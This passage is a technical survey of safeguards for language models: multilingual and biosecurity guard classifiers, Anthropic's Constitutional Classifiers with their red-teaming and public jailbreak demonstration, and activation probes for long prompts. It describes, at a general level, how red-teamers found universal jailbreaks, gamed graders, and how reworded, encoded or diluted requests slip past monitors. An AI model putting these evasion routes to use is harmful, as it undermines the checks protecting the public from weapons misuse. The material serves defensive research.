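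The report compares these rates with the 4.3% from its English benchmarks, which makes the gap between languages look wider than it is. English prompts in the multilingual test had a false positive rate of 22.1%, about the same as Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts. The test itself seems to be harder, and the clear failures are in the Southeast Asian and Indian language groups. The breakdown omits the seven African languages in the training data, for which the developers had switched off one of their translation checks because it rejected accurate translations.

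Lenin and colleagues trained a separate guard model for responses in 17 languages. It scored an F1 of 83.1% on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set, against 78.1% for the best Qwen3Guard model. But its training data came from the same project as the test set, an advantage that may not carry over to real conversations.

### A guard for one subject

General guard models can do badly in a specialised field. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested requests to design toxic proteins, where the dangerous part of an answer is a string of letters standing for amino acids. Most people cannot tell a dangerous string from nonsense, and language models do little better. The best one tested recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that biological software had flagged as plausible toxins.

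The team therefore trained BioSafe-Guard to catch the request instead. They added a numeric output layer to BioLinkBERT-large, a model trained on biomedical papers, and fine-tuned it on 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins. They split the 600 requests into five parts, repeatedly trained on four and tested on the remaining one, and obtained an average F1 of 0.992.

That result amounts to about five mistakes in 600 prompts. Each part contained only 120 prompts, so one more mistake would have changed that part's F1 by about 0.8 points. A separate test gives stronger evidence of recall. BioSafe-Guard caught 98.9% of 631 toxin requests that were not in its training data, compared with about 84% for Llama Guard 3 and about 25% for ShieldGemma. It also blocked three of 300 harmless protein requests (1.0%), but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about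 0.2% to 3%.

The prompts are also too similar. They all come from one protein database, and most of the 631 follow a single English template. The team trained a second classifier on the same 600 prompts but without the biomedical background. It blocked only 0.7% of the harmless protein requests, fewer than BioSafe-Guard, so a test made up only of protein requests would have favoured it. But when the team put it in front of Gemini 3 Flash, it blocked so many general biology exam questions that the system's accuracy on them fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. With BioSafe-Guard, accuracy was 93.2%.

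BioSafe-Guard's detection rate also fell to 92.0% when Quan and colleagues rewrote toxin requests to look like legitimate research, so it missed about seven times as many as before. Someone who wants a toxin has a strong incentive to rewrite the request this way.

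## Classifiers trained from written rules: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

BioSafe-Guard was trained on 600 very similar requests, and it missed more toxin requests when they were reworded. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also cover a narrow subject, mainly CBRN weapons, but their training data is far more varied. Anthropic writes a constitution, a set of rules for what the classifiers should allow and block, and a language model expands the rules into training examples.

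### Writing the constitution

Sharma and colleagues published their constitution on chemical weapons. The part on harmful content mostly concerns the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It covers acquiring and producing them, turning them into weapons, and getting around export controls or suppliers' checks on orders.

The harmless part is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as how common medicines work, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. Some entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and "accessing a college laboratory", deliberately resemble the harmful rules so that the classifier can't simply learn to flag the words "purification" or "laboratory". The harmless part also includes faking an ID and writing ransomware, which are harmful but outside this classifier's scope. The model's own refusals and other detectors are meant to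 catch them.

Adding examples generated from the harmless part improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. These examples contain no attacks, but they help because the team sets the threshold according to how often the classifier interrupts harmless conversations. If the classifier learns to give those conversations low scores, the team can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

Developers can revise the rules after training a classifier. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the constitution and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same kind of revision for a current model. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, by contrast, the developers finalized their constitution before generating any data.

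### From rules to training data

Because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write half of the examples, Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It wrote requests for each rule, then harmful and harmless responses to each request. They prompted a second model to remove any refusals, since refusals labelled as harmful would train the classifier to treat them as harmful.

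The team then varied the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them, changing the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. It also added ordinary harmless requests it had collected from contractors, not from Anthropic's customers.

This process needs very little human labelling, because the rule behind an example largely determines its label. The weakness is that a generated example may not match its rule. This happened when the team had a language model invent new attacks for the training set. Many of the attacks got past the model's refusals but produced answers that had little to do with the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those the helpful-only model gave when asked the question directly.

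Even then, the attacks and a roughly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous topics generally made up less than 2% of the training data. For a later system, the team left both out because the harmless questions were close enough to the harmful rules to blur the boundary between them. Most of the classifiers' performance therefore comes from the rules and the systematic rewriting. Detection improved with more training data and generally improved with more kinds of rewriting.

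### The input classifier

The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model. Its prompt describes the task, includes the conversation and ends with the words "The dialog was". The model classifies the conversation by predicting what comes next.

The prompt also instructs the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, whatever the message contains. The rule is there because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer. It may also block someone who invents a secret alphabet for a children's game.

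For the later system, the team trained both classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that had only learned to predict text. Starting from the finished chatbot gave worse results, probably because it had already been trained to judge harm by a different standard. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

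### How the output classifier stops a response midway

The output classifier reads the response without the request and gives a new score after every token. It predicts whether the complete response will be harmful, so Sharma and colleagues needed only one training label for each response. HaloGuard's streaming guard, by contrast, needed labels that mark where the harm begins.

Let $y$ be 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's prediction after $t$ tokens. The training loss for a response of $T$ tokens is

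$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,p_t).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the loss given earlier for a numeric output layer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the model from drifting too far from what it has learned about language, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss.

Suppose 30% of the training responses that begin with a certain sentence turn out to be harmful. After that sentence, the prediction that minimises the loss is 0.3, even if the sentence shows no sign of harm. As the response continues and it becomes clear whether it is harmful, the best prediction moves towards 0 or 1.

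The simplest choice for $p_t$ is the score $s_t$ that the output layer gives at token $t$. But this doesn't reflect what happens in use, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If a harmless answer briefly scores 0.9 and then returns to 0.1, the user has already lost the rest of it. The team therefore also used the highest score so far:

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{k\le t}s_k.$$

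Using the maximum in the loss trains the classifier to avoid brief false alarms. For example, suppose a harmless response of 100 tokens scores 0.1 at every token except the tenth, where it scores 0.9. With $\omega=0$, the mistake counts once and the classification losses add up to about 12.7. With $\omega=1$, it counts at the tenth token and all 90 after it, and the total is about 210.

Training on the maximum adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team started with $\omega=0$ and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

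A streaming classifier also has to stop a response before harmful text reaches the user. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 responses to jailbreaks, of which the whole system blocked 96.7%. They cut each response that the output classifier caught at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, and asked a language model whether the text before the cut was harmful. It judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The system never blocked another 3.3%, so harmful text could have reached the user in at most about 4.5% of attempts. The judge compared each fragment with a full answer from an unguarded model, so it may have missed fragments that contained a single useful detail.

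The output classifier was somewhat more accurate when it produced its verdict in words, as the input classifier does, but the team kept the numeric output layer because it made streaming simpler.

### Over 3,000 hours of red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues first had people try to break a prototype. Through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws, they invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. Participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the effort is usually described as "over 3,000 hours". The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours.

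#### Grading the answers

A jailbroken model may give a vague or wrong answer, so the team needed to measure how much an answer revealed. For each question, it collected five answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model list their key points. It merged the lists into a rubric that gives one point for each topic an answer covers. An answer passes if it covers at least $\lceil\alpha/2\rceil$ topics, where $\alpha$ is the average number covered by the helpful-only answers and the brackets mean rounding up.

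This makes answers to different questions comparable, but an answer can cover a topic without giving usable instructions. The team found that the highest-scoring reports mostly came from exploiting the grading. Some participants softened the question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the topics. The team believes many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified.

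#### What the red-teamers achieved

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. When the team required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the result shows only that the method can resist determined attackers when false alarms hardly matter. However, participants got more feedback than a real attacker would, because Anthropic usually told them which answers had passed and let them try once more.

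The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different defences in place:

| Defence | Prompts that drew out a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, because participants had often changed a question so much that it no longer asked for anything dangerous. In this sample, refusal training hardly helped, and the input classifier stopped most of the remaining attacks.

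#### From jailbreaks to real harm

Sharma and colleagues used the results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone following a long scientific procedure. In their model, a person has a 95% chance of completing a step if the answer is fully detailed and a 50% chance if it has half the detail. Based on their best red-teamer's performance, they assumed an attacker would get full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average probability of completing a step is then $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$.

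The chance of completing every step of a 50-step procedure is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, without safeguards and $0.77^{50}$, or about two in a million, with them. This is a reduction by a factor of about 36,000, while the paper's own simulation gives a median of about 100,000. For a five-step procedure, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The large reduction depends on assuming many steps and no second attempts. The team acknowledges that real people can often recover from a failed step by asking again, and presents the model only as an illustration.

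### The test on synthetic attacks

The most often quoted figures come from a different system. Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, using more data, more kinds of rewriting and a larger harmless constitution. They generated jailbreaks for ten questions by combining known techniques, and kept only prompts that made a helpful-only model give a harmful answer.

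These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, according to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of the method. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. The announcement gives the number of prompts as 10,000, while the paper lists 5,681 in its held-out set, which used techniques that did not appear in the classifiers' training data. Both numbers are large enough that chance has little effect on these rates.

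The standard for a successful attack was lower than in the red-teaming. An answer had to cover only a quarter of the usual topics, and at least two, though another language model also had to agree that it answered the question. This makes the 4.4% success rate more impressive. However, the team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of its synthetic jailbreaks as possible within set limits on false alarms. This probably improved the result only slightly, because there were only two thresholds to adjust. A more important limitation is that synthetic attacks don't adapt after being blocked, as a person would.

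#### What it cost

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show whether the classifiers caused the increase. If the true increase is 0.38 points, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more each day.

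Chemistry students would notice the classifiers more than most people. In 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues found larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests the small ones were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to separate dangerous content from harmless content.

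The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Almost all of that came from the input classifier, which read about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed. The average exchange in the team's sample had about 19,300 tokens of input, including long documents and earlier messages, and about 600 tokens of output. The estimate uses the prices Anthropic charges customers and assumes the output classifier checks each response once, when it is complete.

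The team also compared its classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted for the same task, with and without written reasoning or 32 examples. The trained classifiers let through fewer attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less. Sonnet is the larger model, so in this case training on a narrow task helped more than general ability.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question held over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

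Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was a borderline case, which needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The prototype survived more hours of attack than the demonstration system, but its high refusal rate may explain much of its success, and the demonstration used different questions. Participants in the demonstration also had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but a company defending a real product could study the attacks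 and retrain.

The grader also refused to mark about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run properly.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. The paper is probably referring to this demonstration, since the earlier HackerOne programme found none.

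### Reading the request and response together

Separate input and output classifiers can miss harm that an attacker spreads across a long context or disguises in the output. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers from 2025 with a single exchange classifier in their January 2026 paper.

The exchange classifier first checks the request alone and can block it. If it doesn't, it checks the response together with the request, several tokens at a time, as the model writes. The team found that the existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation, without any training developed specially for this.

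#### Counting vulnerabilities

To compare the old and new designs, the team again paid red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight CBRN questions and rewards that could reach $25,000 or more. The grading worked as before, and an attack that passed on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. This standard is lower than the one for a universal jailbreak, so the team has more successful attacks to count.

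Some systems faced many more attempts than others, so the team divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts:

$$\text{discovery rate}=1{,}000\times\frac{\text{high-risk vulnerabilities}}{\text{red-teaming queries}}.$$

It counted queries only from participants whose messages the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. Some people may have joined to use the model for free, and their ordinary questions would have made the system look safer.

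Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old design, a rate of 0.0187, and two in the exchange classifier, a rate of 0.0088. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and each query had the same small chance of success, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the exchange classifier about one time in four. The improvement is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference.

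The exchange classifier also seemed to hold up better against the most serious attacks. Red-teamers used four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design to get answers to all eight questions at the required level, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the hours are self-reported.

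The rate also depends on who is attacking and what they are paid for. For later versions of the system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. So a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger system. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the version Anthropic eventually put into production, which adds a probe and a cascade.

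#### The price of a disguise

The two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. These drops are more serious than they look, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would give about 25%. One disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about 85%. A person relying on answers that poor would have trouble with any long procedure.

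The exchange classifier is best placed to catch disguises that make sense only to someone who has read the request. Neither disguise tested was of that kind, so the figures don't show how much accuracy an attacker would lose by using one.

#### Universal jailbreaks after January 2026

When Anthropic announced the production system, it wrote that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme had already used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some against an earlier version with two classifiers in sequence. In February 2026, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

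In August 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, which tested leading models against a standard set of common jailbreaks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which include a classifier trained from a constitution, did not fail. FAR.AI cautions that this result doesn't guarantee security. A fixed set of known attacks is also easier to withstand than a new attack developed by specialists.

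## Probes that read the model's own activations

In Anthropic's production system, a probe checks every exchange, and a separate language model checks only those with a high probe score. The earlier exchange classifier had to process every conversation in full, even though Claude had already processed it to write its answer. A probe avoids almost all of that extra computation by reusing Claude's activations.

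### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces several thousand numbers called activations. These reflect both the token and the text before it, because the model uses that context to predict what comes next. If harmful conversations tend to produce different activations from harmless ones, a very simple classifier may be able to separate the two.

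The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ contains one learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The result $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. A guard model with a classification head uses the same formula, but training a probe adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. To read several layers at once, the developer joins their activation lists into one.

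Computing the logit takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe on $L$ layers with $d$ activations each needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, using 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer:

$$2\times46\times4{,}096\approx377{,}000.$$

A separate classifier with four billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about eight billion in total. By this estimate, it uses about 21,000 times as much computing as the probe.

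The layer count and width are wrong for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376 according to a configuration file posted on Hugging Face. The team may have been thinking of the older Gemma 2 27B, which does have 46 layers, although another file on Hugging Face lists its width as 4,608. With the Gemma 3 figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, and the separate classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many. Gemma 3 27B itself needs roughly 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds about 0.001%.

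Training a probe is less convenient because the developer has to store or recompute the activations. At two bytes per number, all the layers of Gemma 3 27B produce about 0.67 megabytes of activations per token, or 670 megabytes for a 1,000-token exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving this much data out of the processor's fast memory took far longer than running the model again, so they recomputed the activations during training and trained several probes on them at once. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read a single layer halfway through the model, so Kramár and colleagues could save the activations to disk and reuse them.

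### Training a probe to score every token

Like Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, the probe scores every token but learns from one label per exchange. The output classifier learned to give a harmless opening a higher score if similar openings often led to harm. Cunningham and colleagues wanted their probe to give such an opening a low score and raise the score only when harmful text appeared.

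They began by averaging the logits over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad M=16.$$

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one stray token has a logit of +6. The stray token alone would have a harm probability of 99.8%, but the average logit over all 16 is about −3.4, which is a probability of 3%, so the system does not interrupt the answer. But averaging also briefly delays the detection of real harm. If the logits jump from −4 to +3 where harmful text begins, the average becomes positive only at the tenth harmful token.

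In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the running average. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

The team also changed the loss so that positions with high scores count more:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

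As before, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, $\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, and $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. The setting $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

To see the effect, take an exchange with only three averaged logits: −3, −3 and 3. The last position gets 99.5% of the weight.

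| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are what the team wants, low for the opening and high once the harm appears. Equal weights would still penalise the probe heavily for the two low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the new weights almost triple the penalty for it.

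The probe can't lower its loss by scoring everything as harmless, because the weights always add up to one. If all three logits were −3 in a harmful exchange, each would get a third of the weight and the loss would be 3.05.

The probe learned what counts as harmful mostly from a larger classifier, a Constitutional Classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The team had this classifier score the training exchanges, then trained the probe to match those scores. Training on the original yes-or-no labels instead worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

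### What made Anthropic's probe work

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes for Claude Sonnet 4 on their roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges about CBRN weapons, which came from people whose attempts they had not used in training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe trained with neither averaging nor the new weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than the loss based on the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results. Much longer windows did worse, and so did shorter ones, probably because shorter windows smoothed out fewer stray scores.

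A probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. One plausible reason is that earlier layers represent something closer to the wording and later layers something closer to the meaning. Reading every layer also means the developer doesn't have to guess which one is best.

With all these choices, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost as few as the one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This is impressive for a single weighted sum. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting the threshold on WildChat can hide this problem, since WildChat's everyday conversations rarely involve advanced science.

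The 1.4% is also probably somewhat optimistic. The red-teamers had written their attacks against other systems, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. The team also compared design choices on the same attacks that produced the reported result, and cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens.

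### Short attacks in very long prompts

That last limit matters because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, then tested the probes on prompts made almost entirely of code. The harmless prompts combined an ordinary coding question with whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

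These probes give one score to the whole prompt, so they have to combine the values of all its tokens. The simplest method is to take the mean:

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens.

Suppose an attack has 200 tokens with a value of 5, and every other token has a value of −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the mean is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.999 and the probe misses the attack. A separate threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because the attack raises the mean by only about 0.001, and the means of harmless prompts probably vary by much more than that. In the test, the mean probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

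An attention probe learns which tokens are important and gives them more weight. A small neural network first condenses the activations at each token into a shorter list $y_j$. The probe then computes

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}\,(v_h^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}}.$$

In each of the $H$ "heads", one list of learned numbers, $q_h$, determines how much weight a token gets, and another, $v_h$, determines the token's value. The system can keep running totals of the fraction's numerator and denominator, adding to both at each new token. It never has to return to earlier tokens, so it uses little computing even on a long text.

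The extra weight is still not enough if there are too many harmless tokens. Suppose each harmful token in the example has 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The 200 harmful tokens then have 97% of the total weight in the short prompt, and the score is 4.8. In the long prompt they have only 3%, and the score is −0.8. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. (The paper says in one place that this kind of probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but it raised none at all on the harmless ones in the main test.)

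### Looking at ten tokens at a time

Kramár and colleagues solved most of this problem by computing the attention-weighted average separately for every run of ten neighbouring tokens. The probe's score is the highest of these averages:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\alpha_j},\qquad f=\max_t\bar v_t,\qquad w=10.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. The formula describes one head, and the standard version has ten. In the example, any window inside the harmful passage averages 5, however much code surrounds it. Ten tokens are only about seven words, but the probe can use more context than that because the activations at each token also reflect the text before it.

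MultiMax is a simpler design that drops the averaging. Each head takes the highest value it finds anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these together:

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,v_h^{\top}y_j.$$

This prevents dilution completely, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

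The results show both kinds of failure. All of these probes use thresholds that the team chose on short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
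| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The team selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. A hybrid, trained with rolling windows but using MultiMax to score prompts, also did well, missing 1.7% of attacks and flagging 1.9% of harmless prompts, but its overall results were much less certain.

The number of long attacks behind these percentages is unclear. The paper gives it as 436 in one place and 1,718 in another, but nearly all the miss rates correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 231. If the set contained 231 attacks, the rolling-window probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The improvement on 88% is far too large to be due to chance, though the difference between 3.0% and 1.7% could easily be.

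The attacks also suited this method because each harmful request was in one piece. If an attacker scatters the pieces of a request, a rolling-window probe might catch the attack where the model puts them together. But if the model does that only in its answer, a probe that reads only the prompt would miss it. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs and left outputs to future work.

### Training on long prompts directly

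The last row of the table shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data includes some. But in a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, a single layer produces almost 10 gigabytes of activations for a 900,000-token prompt, so a thousand such prompts would need nearly 10 terabytes. That much data doesn't fit in the processors' memory, so the system has to keep moving it in and out. Kramár and colleagues report that this made training 22 times as expensive.

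A large company may find it acceptable to pay 22 times a small amount once, but the cost matters more when researchers want to try many designs. The same team generated and tested about 2,500 kinds of probe using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

AlphaEvolve started from the attention probe and independently found a version of MultiMax. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value in the prompt. It missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless long prompts, slightly worse than the rolling-window probe on both counts. The search was helped by feedback that included results on long prompts, which the probes never trained on.

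Anthropic's probe resembles the "linear, highest moving average" row because it also fires as soon as one moving average is too high, but that row's 13.6% is not a good estimate of its performance. Google's version read one layer and was trained on the plain mean of each prompt, with the moving average added only after training. Anthropic's read every layer and was trained with the moving average and a heavy penalty for isolated high scores. Neither team tested the other's design on its own data, so it is not known whether an all-layer probe would also need rolling windows to handle a million tokens.

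### Later work on hidden states

Anthropic's all-layer probe combines the layers but ignores their order. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use the order as evidence. For each layer, they find the direction in the activations that best separates harmful prompts from safe ones. They then measure how closely a new prompt's activations at its last token point in that direction:

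$$p_l=\frac{h_l\cdot v_l}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert v_l\rVert},$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and $v_l$ is the harmful direction. The result is always between −1 and 1.

For harmful prompts, this number usually starts near zero and rises steadily from layer to layer. For harmless ones, it stays flat or moves up and down. The detector, HERALD, summarises the curve in seven numbers, such as its final height, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first becomes high. A network with about 290 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. Because HERALD reads only the last token, the whole check takes about 262,000 operations per prompt for a typical eight-billion-parameter model, but it can't monitor an answer as the model writes it.

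HERALD had an average F1 of 84.7% to 89.3% on eight public test sets, depending on which of four language models it read. It scored 2.8 to 4.6 points higher than the better of two simpler detectors that used the same model's activations. Li and colleagues also claim that HERALD beat four guard models at detecting jailbreaks in WildJailbreak whichever model it read, but their results support this for only one of the four language models. With OLMo2-7B, HERALD scored 98.4%, against 96.9% for the best guard. With the other three, it scored between 92.1% and 95.8%, behind two of the guards. The paper doesn't name the guards, so readers can't tell whether the comparison included the strongest ones available.

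HERALD and Google's probes judge the request, so they may block a harmful question that the model was about to refuse anyway. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) describes OutGuard, a detector trained to recognise harmful answers instead. It monitors models that accept both images and text, reading their activations as they answer. In training, refusals and warnings counted as safe even if the request was harmful. OutGuard has a separate classifier for each layer, and those that did well in a trial decide by majority vote.

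On a test set similar to its training data, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful cases and blocked 7.5% of safe ones when it read LLaVA 1.6, an open model. It did much worse on XSTest, the collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, to which Li and Zhan had added generated images. OutGuard wrongly blocked 58% of these with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5. Four existing detectors and a retrained version of one of them blocked 71% to 100%, so OutGuard is an improvement, but it would still frustrate many users.

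OutGuard also shows that a detector that reads activations can still need considerable memory and time if its classifiers are large. Its classifiers took up 1.37 gigabytes of memory on top of LLaVA's 13.16, and each decision took about 0.2 seconds on average.

### New models and unfamiliar prompts

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a business that uses Claude or Gemini through an API cannot add its own. The probe's weights also depend on how one particular model represents text. If another model has a different width, its lists of activations are the wrong length for the probe, so its developer has to train a new one.

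Developers may not have to train new probes for every version of the same model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes trained on the base models of four families and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as they had on the base models. Further training had rotated, by up to 35 degrees, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but a probe 35 degrees away from the best direction still picks up about 82% of the difference along it (the cosine of 35°).

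Small technical differences between the computers that train a probe and the servers that run it seem to matter little. Servers may group requests differently or round numbers more coarsely, which slightly changes the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studied 768 probes and found that these changes did no harm when the prompt stayed the same. Typos have a larger effect. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelt token, but that the change fades quickly over the tokens that follow. A probe that reads only one token is therefore likely to be more sensitive to typos than one that averages over several.

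Unfamiliar prompts are a much more serious problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes classified over 98% of prompts correctly when the test data resembled their training data. On other data, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. Some probes were almost always wrong, which is far worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

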